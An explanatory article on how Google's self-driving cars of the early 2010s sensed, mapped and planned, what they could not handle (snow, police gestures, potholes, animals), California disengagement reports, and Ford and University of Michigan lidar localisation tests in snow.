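# Self-driving cars in snow, with traffic police, and with animals and unexpected obstacles

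## How a self-driving car of the early 2010s sensed, planned and steered

A self-driving car is a road vehicle in which software controls the steering, accelerator and brakes. The cars that made the idea famous in the early 2010s grew out of races held between 2004 and 2007 by DARPA, the US military's research agency. A Carnegie Mellon University team that included the engineer Chris Urmson won the last of these, the Urban Challenge, a 60-mile race on city-like streets. Google began its project in 2009 under Sebastian Thrun, whose Stanford group had won the 2005 race, and Urmson joined that year. According to MIT Technology Review's *Hidden Obstacles for Google's Self-Driving Cars* (2014), Google's cars had safely driven more than 700,000 miles by August 2014, but Urmson still listed snow and a police officer's waving arms among the things they could not handle.

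Older schemes for automatic driving often relied on equipment or markings in the road. General Motors promised radio-guided cars by 1960 in its exhibit at the 1939 World's Fair, and the experimental vehicles of around 1970 slowly followed painted lines. Google's cars used ordinary streets with no added equipment. They used perception-based control, in which software estimates the scene from sensor data, then chooses steering and braking based on that estimate. Because the car responds to the road only through this estimate, it drives as though the lane were empty if the estimate omits a cyclist.

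### What the sensors delivered

A reporter for The Atlantic Cities was the first journalist to ride in one of these cars on city streets, in Mountain View, California. The car was a white Lexus RX 450h, one of about two dozen prototypes. Brian Torcellini, the lead test driver, sat behind the wheel, and the software lead, Dmitri Dolgov, sat beside him with a laptop.

A bucket-shaped lidar with 64 lasers spun on the roof ten times a second. Lidar measures distance by timing the return of laser pulses. An echo that arrives after about 333 nanoseconds comes from a surface 50 metres away. Each turn produced a cloud of 3D points all around the car. Thrun and Urmson explained the system at a robotics conference in 2011, and Popular Science (2011) reported that its "heart" was a 64-beam unit made by Velodyne. The trade magazine Earth Imaging Journal identifies the model on Google's earlier fleet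 of Toyota Priuses as the HDL-64E.

Velodyne's *HDL-64E S2 and S2.1 High Definition LiDAR Sensor User's Manual* lists a rate of about 1.33 million measurements a second, or 133,333 per turn at ten turns a second, with a typical distance error under 2 centimetres. The beams spread apart with distance. Each laser takes a reading every 0.17 degrees around the circle, and the upper 32 lasers point a third of a degree apart vertically. At 50 metres that leaves gaps of about 15 centimetres sideways and 29 centimetres up and down, so the sensor records roughly 19 points per turn on an adult half a metre wide and 1.7 metres tall. At 100 metres it records about five on the same adult.

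Range also depends on how much light a surface reflects. Velodyne rates the sensor at 120 metres for cars and foliage, which reflect about 80 percent of the light, and at 50 metres for pavement, which reflects about 10 percent.

The Lexus also carried radar, with a range of about 150 metres. Radar gives a much coarser outline than lidar, but it measures closing speed directly from the change in the echo's frequency. Google had fitted four radars to the bumpers of the Priuses so the cars could handle fast freeway traffic. A camera facing out through the windshield captured details that lidar and radar cannot, most importantly the colour of a traffic light.

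### What the map supplied

Every decision began with localisation, which means working out the car's position on a prior map (a detailed map that Google had made before the car drove the route). GPS gave a rough position, but it can be off by several metres, enough to put the car in the wrong lane. The usual remedy is to match live lidar returns to the surfaces stored in the map. The best match gives the car's position, usually to within centimetres.

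Making such a map took a lot of work. According to Scientific American's *Hands-Off Training* (2011), a person first drove the route in a test car while its sensors recorded everything, and Google then loaded part of the result onto the car's hard drive. By 2014 a special sensor vehicle made several passes over each route, and computers and people went through the data metre by metre, including driveways. The finished map contained lane widths and curvature, crosswalks, speed limits, school zones and the positions of traffic lights. Urmson described the method as a way to "bootstrap some common sense" into the computer.

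Traffic lights are the best example of how the car combined its map with live sensing. Fairfield and Urmson (2011) note in *Traffic Light Mapping and Detection* that only vision can tell whether a standard light is red or green. Finding a small coloured lamp in a whole street scene is hard, since brake lights and shop signs are also small and red, so they stored each light's three-dimensional position in the map. The software can then use the car's position to predict where the light should appear in the camera image, and only has to read the colour there. The map also records which movements each light controls, which would be hard to work out from a camera image of a row of lamps over a wide junction. They had mapped more than four thousand lights this way.

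The map could not hold anything that moves, so the car relied entirely on live sensing to detect other cars, cyclists and pedestrians. If the city put up a new traffic light overnight, the car would not respond to it, but it would still slow or stop for any traffic its sensors picked up in its path. Stop signs were a partial exception, because Google had added live detection of unmapped ones to deal with roadworks. It told MIT Technology Review that its cars could identify almost all of them.

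Other roboticists had doubts about so much preparation. John Leonard of MIT, who had led a rival team in the Urban Challenge, admired the results but pointed out that people had picked out the signs, lights and crosswalks in advance. He considered this a very different achievement from releasing a robot with little prior information about its surroundings. He researched simultaneous localisation and mapping, in which a vehicle builds its map as it drives. Urmson, however, counted the value of maps among the key lessons of the DARPA races.

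A map turns a hard recognition problem into an easier check, but only while the map is right. Urmson told Scientific American that if a road agency shifted the lanes half a lane to the left and changed nothing else, the car would probably be confused. Google addressed this partly by updating its maps, using data that cars sent to the mapping team when they sensed an unexpected new pole or sign, and partly by improving live sensing. On the Mountain View ride, the Lexus stopped for a construction worker holding a temporary STOP sign that was not on the map, and went on when he flipped it to SLOW.

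### From a cloud of points to the pedals

Once the car knew its position, the software had to identify the objects around it from the raw sensor returns. It first separated each clump of points from the road and the background, a step called detection, and then assigned the clump to a category such as car, pedestrian or bicycle, which is called classification. Dolgov's laptop showed vehicles as purple boxes, cyclists as red and pedestrians as yellow, over the grey prior map. Urmson recalled that in the early days the team was lucky if the software could tell a car from a pedestrian.

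A single turn of the lidar shows where an object is but not where it is going. Tracking software estimates the object's speed and path by linking detections of it over time. Someone walking at 1.4 metres per second moves 14 centimetres between turns, about the gap between neighbouring lidar readings at 50 metres. Two turns are therefore hardly enough to tell a slow walker from a person standing still, and the estimate takes several turns to settle.

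A probabilistic model then estimated what each object would do next from its category and its recent behaviour. The category mattered because a bicycle and a parked van can appear to have the same speed but are likely to behave differently. Pedestrians at crosswalks were an early difficulty, since some wait for the signal, some cross against it, and some stand on the kerb without intending to cross. In a scene that Google staged for the reporter, a cyclist held out her left arm, the camera picked up the gesture, the software classified it as a turn signal, and the car slowed to let her cut across.

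The planning software compared these predictions with the car's own speed and path. It could calculate, for example, that stopping at a yellow light would be more dangerous than going through. It also followed cautious rules written by engineers, such as waiting briefly after a light turned green, because collisions with drivers who run red lights tend to happen then. The team kept revising the software. At first the car followed one fixed path for every left turn and varied only its speed. Engineers then noticed that a car already rolling towards a green light takes a different line from one starting at rest, so they had the software compute a new path for each turn.

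Finally, a controller decided how far to turn the wheel and how hard to brake or accelerate. *Towards fully autonomous driving* (Levinson, Askeland and colleagues, 2011) describes the controller on Junior, a Stanford research car, which continuously selected throttle, brake and steering to keep the ride comfortable and the car close to its planned path. Then the cycle started again. At 50 km/h, a car travelled 1.4 metres during one turn of the lidar.

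### When the software could not continue

On West Middlefield Road, the Lexus came to about a dozen orange cones guiding traffic to the right. It slowed, announced that the lane was blocked, and made several false starts but didn't merge, although no car was coming up behind. Torcellini took the wheel and steered around the cones. Based on what he had seen on his laptop, Dolgov thought the software had detected the cones correctly but the planner had been too conservative to change lanes. The team would later import the car's log of the run and make it a test case in which the correct response was to change lanes.

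Such a handover from the automated system to the human test driver is called a disengagement. California long required companies to report their disengagements every year. Under the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, the term covered detected failures of the technology and cases where safety required the driver to take over at once. The count is an imprecise measure because a driver may take over when the car would have coped. Later on the same ride, a utility truck cut in and Torcellini braked, though he believed the car would have stopped by itself. The team could check this by simulating the seconds that followed. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) still published these reports in February 2026, when California DMV (2026) put a year's testing at more than 9 million miles. Two months later, it announced rules that focus instead on system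 failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026).

The most important distinction in the usual classification of these vehicles is whether they need someone like Torcellini to supervise them. SAE International's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sets out six levels, from 0 to 5. Up to Level 2 the car is supervised, meaning a person must watch the road the whole time and catch whatever the software misses. At Level 3 the person may look away but must take over on request. At Level 4 and above the system does all the driving and responds to its own failures, so the car can be driverless. Google was aiming for a driverless car and testing it under supervision. In 2011 each car had two people aboard, and Urmson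 said that without them it would drive pretty well until something unexpected happened.

A driverless car needs substitutes for the person who takes the wheel, and California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the text of the 2026 rules, defines the main ones:

- The **operational design domain** is the set of conditions in which a driving system is designed to work, including the kind of road, the weather and the time of day. A company can keep a weakness harmless by leaving the condition out, provided the car can tell when it has arrived.
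- The **minimal risk condition** is the stable, stopped state that the car should reach when it cannot or should not continue the trip. The definition requires the stop to reduce the risk of a crash, but does not specify where the car should stand.
- **Remote assistance** comes from staff at a distance who answer the car's questions or suggest a path. The software goes on steering and braking. A person who does those things over a data link in real time is a remote driver, for whom the rules have a separate definition.

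### Stopping distance and sensing range

Physics limits what any of this software can achieve. A car of mass m at speed v has kinetic energy ½mv², and the tyres can take it away with a force of at most μmg, where μ is the coefficient of friction between tyre and road and g is 9.81 m/s². Setting the energy equal to force times distance gives the shortest braking distance:

d = v²/(2μg)

The braking distance does not depend on the car's mass. At 50 km/h it is about 14 metres on a dry road (μ = 0.7) and about 49 metres on packed snow (μ = 0.2). The distance grows with the square of the speed, so doubling the speed to 100 km/h increases these to 56 and 197 metres. Lidar, radar and cameras do not measure μ directly, so the software has to assume a value or infer one, for instance from slipping wheels.

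The car also keeps moving while the software makes up its estimate. If t is the time from the first echo to the first bite of the brakes, the car covers a further distance vt, and the total has to fit inside the range R at which the sensors can pick up an obstacle:

vt + v²/(2μg) ≤ R

Solving for v gives the highest speed from which the car can still stop for something stationary in its lane. If t is a quick half second, or five turns of the lidar, Velodyne's two rated ranges give the following limits.

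| Obstacle comes into range at | Dry road (μ = 0.7) | Packed snow (μ = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 m (as dark as pavement) | 83 km/h | 47 km/h |
| 120 m (as bright as a car or foliage) | 134 km/h | 75 km/h |

The 50-metre row somewhat understates the range at which the car would sense a person in a dark coat, because pavement also lies at a shallow angle to the beam and an upright figure does not. Still, at 50 km/h, an ordinary town speed, the car needs 56 metres in all to stop on packed snow, so it would reach an obstacle first sensed at 50 metres at about 18 km/h.

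Slow recognition is as much of a problem as short sensor range. At 50 km/h, the car travels 14 metres during each extra second the software takes to decide what an object is, or whether it is real. That equals the entire braking distance on a dry road. A planner that brakes for every doubtful echo avoids this delay, but it also stops for hazards that do not exist or do not matter.

R also depends on a clear line of sight. When one object hides another from the sensors (occlusion), R can fall to a few metres, whatever the lidar's rated range. Urmson liked to tell of a test drive on which the car stopped at a crosswalk for no reason he could see. He had begun to blame a software bug when an elderly woman stepped out from behind a row of parked cars.

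## What the Google car of 2012 to 2015 could not handle

Google's engineers were fairly open about what the car could not do. Google's August 2012 blog post *The self-driving car logs more miles on new wheels* reported 300,000 miles under computer control without an accident. It also said the team still had to master snow-covered roads and temporary construction signals, among other things. Two years and 400,000 miles later, Urmson gave MIT Technology Review a much longer list of things the car could not handle.

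That list includes both weaknesses the team knew about from how the car worked and conditions nobody had tried. The table separates them and shows which step fails in each case. The middle column is partly inference, because Urmson mostly described outcomes.

| Limit in August 2014 | Step that fails | Tried or not |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Sensing and the map (expected) | Never driven |
| Heavy rain | Sensing (expected) | Not tested, for safety reasons |
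| Big open parking lots, multilevel garages | Unclear | Not attempted |
| Traffic light with the sun directly behind it | Sensing: glare blinds the camera | Known weakness, fix under way |
| New traffic light missing from the map | The map | Known weakness |
| Pothole, or open manhole without cones | Sensing | Known weakness |
| Rock or crumpled paper | Classification | Known weakness: the car tries to steer around both |
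| Police officer waving from the roadside | Interpretation | Known weakness, no trial described |

### Snow and rain

Google had not driven its cars in snow, so it had no snow failures to report. In January 2015 Urmson told reporters in Detroit that the company did not intend to offer a self-driving car in snowy areas in the near term. His reasons, as Insurance Journal (2015) reported them, were that "in Mountain View, it doesn't snow" and that there were plenty of easier places to begin. He still thought a fully autonomous car was probably less than five years away.

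The car's design gave reasons to expect trouble in snow. The software looked for differences between the live scene and a prior map of the empty road. A parked van changes only one part of the scene, while a snowfall changes nearly every surface at once and hides the lane markings. Falling flakes can also reflect laser pulses. These were only predictions, and nobody at Google could yet have said which effect would stop the car first or how much snow it would take.

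Google had some experience with rain. Waymo's *Sensing in the rain. The limits of self-driving in sunny California* (2016) reproduces a text that Google issued in December 2015, a year before the project became a separate company called Waymo. The lasers detected raindrops and, on cold mornings, clouds of exhaust, so the engineers trained the software to ignore those echoes and still find the objects behind them. They also built a kind of windscreen wiper for the sensor dome. The radar worked well through both rain and exhaust. The software estimated how hard it was raining and drove more cautiously in the wet, and in a bad storm the car pulled over and waited.

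The car still did not drive through storms, but it could recognise one and stop. This was progress since August 2014, when Urmson had ruled out testing in heavy rain altogether. Leaving a condition out of the operational design domain is reasonably safe when the car can recognise that condition and stop.

Google was much further behind on snow. In the same December text, it said it was only "beginning to collect data" in rainy and snowy conditions. Business Insider's *Google's self-driving cars have driven over 2 million miles* reported that the company had still not picked a site for testing in snow and extreme cold. John Krafcik, who by then ran the project, had said in July 2016 that "serious snow testing" was still to come. *Google's Waymo Is Testing Self-Driving Minivans in the Snow* (Korosec, 2017) reported that he posted a picture of the company's minivans in the snow near Lake Tahoe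 in March 2017.

### A waving officer, a rock and a hole

According to MIT Technology Review, the software registered pedestrians simply as moving, column-shaped blurs of pixels. Urmson agreed that the car would therefore miss a police officer at the side of the road who was frantically waving for traffic to stop. The sensors would have detected a person and roughly where that person was heading, but the software had no step for interpreting the wave as an instruction.

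The lidar's resolution explains part of this. At 50 metres, its readings are so widely spaced that only about one per turn lands on an arm 60 centimetres long and 8 centimetres thick. At 15 metres, about twelve do. Lidar alone is therefore a poor way to read a gesture from any useful distance.

But Google's software could recognize some gestures. The Robot Report describes a method that measures the distance between a cyclist's hand and head and the angle of the elbow to determine whether the cyclist is signaling a turn or a stop. ITPro's *Google's self-driving car tested in Mountain View* quotes Urmson's list of things the software could detect in 2014, which includes a stop sign held up by a crossing guard.

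A cyclist's hand signals and a hand-held stop sign are both easier to interpret than a police officer's directions. A cyclist uses a few standard signals and rides in a predictable place, and a stop sign has the same shape and wording whoever holds it. An officer can stand almost anywhere, may stop one lane while waving another forward, and can overrule the traffic light that the car has located on its map.

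In his March 2015 TED talk, *How a driverless car sees the road*, Urmson said that the car "should understand" an officer standing in the road to mean stop, and should continue when the officer signals it to go. He gave no figures for how often it did either. Continuing is harder than stopping. The car will stop for anyone standing in its lane, because that person is an obstacle, but to continue it has to recognise the gesture, determine that the person making it has authority, and perhaps disregard a red light. *Five challenges for self-driving cars*, a Science News article from shortly after this period, still gave an officer waving vehicles through a red light as its example of a scene such cars struggled to interpret.

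The car could detect a rock or a crumpled piece of paper but could not tell what it was. Urmson said the car would try to drive around either one.

A car travelling at 50 km/h on a dry road needs about 21 metres to stop, including half a second before the brakes engage. At that distance, each rotation of the lidar gives only about five readings of an object 20 centimetres across. These show the object's position and approximate size, but not its weight or stiffness, which determine how it would affect the tyres. A human driver uses other clues, such as colour, texture or the way paper shifts in the wind. A camera can record those, but the software needs a way to use them.

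Steering around both is sensible on an empty street, but riskier with a cyclist alongside or a truck close behind. John Leonard described a similar case to Scientific American in 2011. A box falls onto the road, and the system has a split second to choose between driving through it and swerving, which might be worse. If the software cannot tell an empty box from a full one, it has to choose without the most important information.

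Potholes and open manholes fail at an earlier step. Urmson conceded that the car could not detect a pothole, or an uncovered manhole unless someone had put cones around it. The geometry shows why lidar in particular has trouble. Suppose the sensor sits at height h and the near edge of a hole of width w is a distance D away. A beam that just clears the near edge drops by only about

wh/D

before it reaches the far side. For a 60-centimetre manhole 20 metres ahead and a sensor 2 metres up, that is 6 centimetres, however deep the shaft. The opening also takes up only a sixth of a degree vertically, half the gap between neighbouring lasers, so at any given moment there is about an even chance that no laser points into it. A bottomless hole and a slight dip in the asphalt produce nearly the same data until the car is close.

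### Ducks and other birds

The project's most famous encounter with an animal happened early in 2015, when one of the cars came upon a woman in an electric wheelchair chasing a duck in circles on a Mountain View street. The car slowed down and nobody was hurt. Urmson showed the recording in his TED talk and pointed out that the state's driving handbook has no advice for this situation.

He used the scene again at a symposium in Ypsilanti, Michigan. Government Technology's *Google Tests Autonomous Cars for Weird Situations on Surface Streets* reports that he said the right response was to conclude "this is weird" and let the whole thing play out. According to the article, a human driver might watch the woman and the duck and go when there seemed to be a gap, whereas the Google car would wait until its sensors no longer registered anything in the way.

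The car coped with the duck even though the software's only categories for moving objects were vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian. Waymo's *Scenes from the street, June 2015* (2015), another of Google's monthly texts, gives the rule for everything else, which is to slow down when unsure what something is or what it will do, and to stop when in doubt.

This is a good rule, and its success here is the strongest evidence from these years that a car can handle a scene its engineers never imagined. But the scene was an easy one, because it unfolded slowly in plain view and the wheelchair was reason enough to slow down, whether or not the software detected the duck. The rule also works only when the software registers uncertainty. To software that ignores arms, an officer on the pavement looks like any other pedestrian, and an open manhole looks like road, so neither would make the car cautious.

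Google published very little else about animals. The TED talk includes a clip of a bird flying across the car's path, about which Urmson says only, "The car reacts to that." He did not explain whether the car braked, or whether braking for a bird is a good idea when the driver behind may not expect it. The accounts of his two talks and the June text mention no dogs, deer or livestock, and give no count of encounters or false alarms. They don't show how the car would have dealt with a deer at highway speed, and the duck is not evidence either way.

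### The first disengagement report

The disengagement reports that California required soon provided more systematic evidence than anecdotes. Eleven companies held permits to test self-driving cars on the state's public roads, and seven of them had to file their first reports by 1 January 2016. Google's report covered 24 September 2014 to 30 November 2015. Its cars did most of their public-road driving in suburbs in and around Mountain View, according to Automotive Fleet's *Google's Self-Driving Software Still Learning*.

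Google's total was 341 disengagements in 424,331 miles, or one every 1,244 miles. Government Technology's *Self-Driving Cars in California Handed Control to Human Drivers Thousands of Times* lists the other companies' figures, most of which are much worse. Mercedes-Benz had 967 in 1,337 miles and Bosch 625 in 935. Nissan averaged about 14 miles per disengagement, Delphi 41 and Volkswagen 57. Tesla reported none but did not state how far it had driven. Each company chose its own roads, however, so the figures do not come from a common test.

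Google's filing to the state divided its 341 cases by cause:

| Cause given by Google | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Perception discrepancy | 119 | 35% |
| Software discrepancy | 80 | 23% |
| Unwanted manoeuvre of the car | 55 | 16% |
| Hardware discrepancy | 39 | 11% |
| Recklessly behaving road user | 23 | 7% |
| Weather conditions | 13 | 4% |
| Wrong prediction of another road user | 8 | 2% |
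| Construction zone | 3 | 1% |
| Emergency vehicle | 1 | less than 1% |

In 272 of these cases the system detected a fault and handed control to the test driver. In the other 69 the driver took control for safety. Google replayed those 69 in simulation and concluded that the car would have hit something in 13 of them.

Perception was the largest single problem, well ahead of bad driving by other people. Reckless road users and wrong predictions together account for only 31 cases, about 9 percent. This fits the general picture of a car that was weaker at estimating the scene than at controlling the wheel and pedals. The label "perception discrepancy" is broad, however, and readers cannot tell from it alone whether the software missed an object, detected one that wasn't there or put a real one in the wrong category.

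The table has no rows for animals or police signals. If a test driver took over because an officer was directing traffic, the case could be recorded under perception, unwanted manoeuvre or something else, and a reader could not identify it from the totals. The low count of 13 weather cases is weak evidence that the cars could handle snow, because heavy snow would have been rare in suburban Mountain View and the team could decide when to send the cars out.

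### Miles on chosen roads

Google had been selecting its test conditions from the start. In May 2012, in Nevada, its car passed the first driving test that any US state had set for a self-driving vehicle. IEEE Spectrum's *How Google’s Autonomous Car Passed the First U.S. State Self-Driving Test*, based on the test log and emails, reported that Google had chosen the route and limited the road and weather conditions the car could encounter. Google's engineers still had to take control twice. Avoiding hazards is a responsible way to test a prototype on public roads, but it limits what anyone can conclude from the mileage.

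A little arithmetic makes the point. A fleet's overall failure rate r is an average over the conditions it drives in, weighted by the share of miles w in each:

r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ + …

If none of the miles are driven in snow, the failure rate in snow drops out of the sum, and r is the same however well or badly the car would drive in snow. Google's rate was one disengagement every 1,244 miles. If 5 percent of the driving had been in snow, and the car had needed help every 10 miles there, the overall rate would have been one every 174 miles with the same software.

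More driving in sunshine does not help with this. If a car drives n miles in some condition without a failure, a standard rule of thumb puts the 95 percent upper limit on its failure rate in that condition at about 3/n. A million miles without a failure gives a limit of about three failures per million miles. The rule gives no limit for a condition in which the car has never driven.

Schoettle and Sivak (2015), two researchers at the University of Michigan, raised this problem during the testing in *A Preliminary Analysis of Real-World Crashes Involving Self-Driving Vehicles*, which compared the crash records of self-driving and conventional cars. Google's cars drove 99 percent of the self-driving miles. The self-driving cars had 11 crashes in about 1.2 million miles, or 9.1 per million, against 1.9 per million for conventional cars before correcting for crashes that drivers don't report.

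None of the 11 crashes was the self-driving car's fault, eight were rear-end collisions, and the margins of error overlapped after the correction. The paper also warned that the comparison was not like for like, because the self-driving cars had faced mostly easier conditions, avoiding snowy areas for instance.

A companion paper, *Should We Require Licensing Tests and Graduated Licensing for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (Sivak and Schoettle, 2015), argued that self-driving cars do not benefit from practice in easy conditions as new drivers do. A teenager who practises on quiet, dry roads becomes better prepared for difficult ones, because steering and braking become automatic and leave more attention for hazards. According to the paper, a self-driving car without the hardware and software for snow gains nothing from experience elsewhere. The paper also pointed out that Google had not disclosed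 how many of its miles were at night or on limited-access roads.

Google's cars drove in light rain, slowed in heavier rain and stopped in storms, which looks more like a matter of degree. "Either has it or does not" is therefore probably too simple. Some software must also carry over to snow, since a program that predicts a cyclist's path in July is still useful in January. But the main argument holds for the parts that snow affects directly. No amount of clean lidar data from California shows whether the software can find a lane under snow.

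### Were the remaining problems just next on the list?

Urmson did not deny any of these gaps, but he disagreed with other roboticists about what kind of gaps they were. He suggested to MIT Technology Review that questions like the rock and the pothole might be unresolved only because his engineers had not got to them yet. He expected progress "more quickly than many people think," and his personal deadline was to have the car ready by the time his 11-year-old son turned 16, the legal driving age in California.

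Steven Shladover, a transport researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, complained that after 700,000 safe miles the public seemed to think all the technical issues were solved, which was "simply not the case." Leonard told the New York Times, in a remark quoted by MIT News, that he had "amazing respect for Google" but worried that the public misunderstood what it had accomplished.

Shladover's complaint is compatible with Urmson's view, since a long list of unsolved problems may still be a list of easy ones. MIT Technology Review attributed a stronger claim to researchers in general, that the remaining problems would get harder and harder, and gave Leonard as its example. He wondered whether some manoeuvres were beyond the sensors of the day, such as a left turn into fast oncoming traffic. To make that turn, the car has to measure the speed of vehicles that are still far away.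 At that distance lidar returns only a few points per vehicle, and more programming can't recover data that the sensors didn't collect.

He had made a broader argument in Scientific American three years earlier. An experimental car in the 1990s had driven from Washington, D.C., to San Diego without human intervention for 98.2 percent of the trip, but he argued that the last 1.8 percent was still the challenge. He said it required common-sense reasoning that no amount of mapping could supply, and that the extreme cases "at the tails of the curve" only became more difficult.

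Sivak and Schoettle mention a 2015 drive across the United States in which a person had to drive about 34 of 3,400 miles, or 1 percent. This percentage is not strictly comparable with the one for the 1990s car, which steered itself but needed a person to work the pedals. Even so, both show that a figure like 99 percent is not very informative when the difficulty is concentrated in the remaining miles.

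Engineers often call this remainder the long tail, meaning the many kinds of road event that are individually rare but together common. If there were 1,000 such kinds, each occurring once per million miles on average, a car would meet one of them about every 1,000 miles. After 1.3 million miles, roughly Google's total in November 2015, around 270 of the kinds would not yet have occurred. Enabling the car to handle ten kinds would take care of only 1 percent of these encounters, so quick and competent engineers could still have most of the work ahead of them.

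Urmson's reply, in effect, was that nobody had to write a rule for the duck because the car was already programmed to slow down in unfamiliar situations. He could also point to a decent record. Google's list of unsolved problems in August 2012 included temporary construction signals, and by 2014 the car could obey a handheld stop sign, although Urmson admitted that he could still design a construction zone that would "befuddle the car." Google had made similar progress with rain by the end of 2015.

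His explanation works best for problems where the sensors deliver the information and the engineers need time to use it. It may well fit the police officer at close range, and perhaps the rock. It is weaker for the manhole, because the lidar receives almost no useful data until late. Snow provided no evidence for either side yet, since Google had barely begun to look into it. When asked soon afterwards about driving in all weathers, Leonard told Science News that he had seen promising results for rain, "but snow is a hard one."

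## Ford's snow tests in Michigan: finding the lane under snow

In January 2016, a year after Urmson had ruled out snowy areas for the near term, Ford announced at the Detroit auto show that its self-driving cars were driving in snow. Ford developed the cars with the University of Michigan, where the roboticists Ryan Eustice and Edwin Olson led the work. The announcement was mainly about how the cars work out their position when snow hides the lane markings.

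### What Ford announced

Ford (2016) said it ran the tests in Michigan, "including at Mcity", a 32-acre mock town at the University of Michigan. Ford Authority's *Ford First Major Automaker To Test An Autonomous Vehicle In The Snow* (2016) reported that the cars also drove on public roads, but Ford's release does not name any.

The test cars were Fusion Hybrid sedans. *Robust Localization in 3D Prior Maps for Autonomous Driving* (Wolcott, 2016), a doctoral thesis that Eustice supervised and Ford partly funded, lists the sensors on the joint project's cars. Each had four small Velodyne HDL-32E lidars, a camera, a radar and an inertial navigation unit, which measures the car's own movement. The team preferred several small lidars to one large HDL-64E partly because the car could still make an emergency manoeuvre if one of the small ones failed.

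A car first drives the route in good weather and builds a 3D map, and software labels the traffic signs, trees and buildings. When snow later hides the ground, the car detects these landmarks, works out its position from them and uses the map to find the lane. Jim McBride, Ford's technical leader for autonomous vehicles, said that the car's ordinary stability and traction control worked alongside the driving software.

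Ford called itself the first automaker to test fully autonomous vehicles in snow. Fortune (2016) attributed the claim to Ford and said it might be true among traditional carmakers, since no other had publicly shared information about such tests. The University of Michigan's *Autonomous cars in snow* was more cautious, saying the researchers "believe" these were the first such tests.

Neither announcement gave the distance driven, the depth of the snow, the car's speed or the number of times a person took over. People were certainly on board, because an employee named Williams recalled a coworker monitoring the computers from the back seat in a Ford text reprinted in MyAutoWorld's *Ford Autonomous Research Vehicle Can Navigate in Winter* (2016). McBride said Ford "eventually" wanted its cars to detect worsening conditions and decide whether to continue. A driverless car would need that ability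 to stay within its operational design domain.

The announcement shows that Ford drove a supervised car in snow, but not how well the car drove. The measurements come from the university's research papers.

### How snow spoils a map of the road surface

The leading lidar method of localisation at the time matched the brightness of the road surface to a stored map. Levinson and Thrun described a version in 2010. Their map divided the ground into a grid and stored the average and spread of how strongly each cell reflected the lidar's infrared light. Paint is brighter than asphalt, so lane lines, patches and tar seams form a pattern that the car can compare with its live scan.

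Snow covers this pattern and can also create a false one. *Fast LIDAR Localization using Multiresolution Gaussian Mixture Maps* (Wolcott and Eustice, 2015) shows a lidar image of a lightly snow-covered road on which tyre tracks look like lane markings. This may be worse than a blank surface, because the software can match the tracks to the painted lines on the map and report a wrong position.

A smooth film of meltwater reflects much of the laser light away from the car, like a mirror. *LiDAR Snowfall Simulation for Robust 3D Object Detection* models this effect and shows ground points disappearing from the scan under a water layer 0.53 millimetres deep.

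Ploughs and passing traffic also change the shape of the ground by piling snow along the edges of the road. Kurup and Bos (2021) note in *DSOR*, a study of lidar in severe winter weather, that these piles sometimes change enough within a day to confuse software that relies on recognisable features.

### Matching what stands above the road

Wolcott and Eustice replaced brightness with height. Their map is a grid of cells 20 centimetres wide, each representing a column of space from the ground up. To build it, they sorted all the lidar points from the mapping drive into these columns and described the heights in each column with a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of bell curves. Two curves per cell were enough. Under a tree, for example, a narrow curve describes the ground and a broad one describes the branches. A kilometre of city map took up less than 30 megabytes.

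To find its position, the car tries out different places on the map and asks how well each would explain its current scan. Suppose that, for one candidate position, lidar point i falls in a cell with curves j, each having a weight wⱼ, a mean height μⱼ and a spread σⱼ. If the point's height is zᵢ, the score of that position is

score = Σᵢ log Σⱼ wⱼ N(zᵢ; μⱼ, σⱼ)

where N(z; μ, σ) = exp(−(z − μ)²/(2σ²)) / (σ√(2π)) is the height of the bell curve at z. The position with the highest score is the best estimate.

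Suppose the lidar records a point 3 metres up on the front of a building. At the correct position, the point falls in a cell whose map entry includes a broad curve covering the building front, and the point adds about −2 to the score. If the candidate position is half a metre off, the point may fall in a pavement cell whose only curve is at ground level, with a spread of 5 centimetres. The point then adds about −1,800, because the map shows nothing at that height. Together, the contributions from thousands of points on walls, poles and trees single out one position.

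By the same arithmetic, ten centimetres of snow on a flat street puts each ground point two spreads above its expected height, which adds a penalty of about 2 units per point. The penalty is nearly the same at every candidate position, so the ranking hardly changes. Snow piled unevenly against a kerb causes more trouble because it can fit some wrong positions better than others.

Trying every position and heading would take too long, so the software starts with large blocks of candidate positions. For each block, it computes an upper limit on the score of any position inside. If it has already found a position that scores higher than that limit, it discards the block. Otherwise, it divides the block and repeats. This technique, called branch and bound, gives the same answer as an exhaustive search. In one example, it searched an area of 25 by 25 metres in about two seconds, with about 1 percent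 as many evaluations as an exhaustive search.

In normal driving the software already had a rough estimate of the car's position, so it searched a smaller area and produced three or four matches a second. At 50 km/h the car travels 3.5 to 4.6 metres between matches. A Kalman filter, which combines uncertain measurements by weighting each one by its reliability, updated the position between matches using data from the inertial unit.

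Wolcott later added a second map for the reflectivity of the road surface and multiplied the two likelihoods together, so that the car could use paint where it was visible and structure elsewhere. A passing van produces points where the map shows empty space, and a few penalties of −1,800 would outweigh hundreds of good matches. He therefore also mixed a small uniform probability into each likelihood to allow for points unrelated to the map. If that share is 10 percent, spread over a height range of 30 metres, the worst penalty for any point, including one from a snowflake in mid-air, is about −6.

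### Errors with and without snow

Wolcott and Eustice tested their method on a 3-kilometre route through downtown Ann Arbor, once in ordinary weather and once with snow falling and lying on the ground. For comparison, they ran their own version of the brightness method on the same data. The table also includes the combined method from Wolcott's thesis, and its clear-weather entry is a range over two drives. All figures are root-mean-square errors, a kind of average that gives extra weight to large errors.

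| What the car matches | Clear: along / across the road | Snow: along / across the road |
|---|---|---|
| Road brightness | 12.4 / 8.0 cm | 73.4 / 62.9 cm, with help from GPS |
| Height | 15.5 / 10.3 cm | 18.0 / 9.4 cm |
| Height and brightness | 10.8–11.6 / 9.1–9.8 cm | 11.8 / 10.9 cm |

In clear weather, matching by brightness was slightly more accurate than matching by height. In snow, brightness matching rarely succeeded, and without GPS the estimated position kept drifting away from the true one. Snow had almost no effect on height matching.

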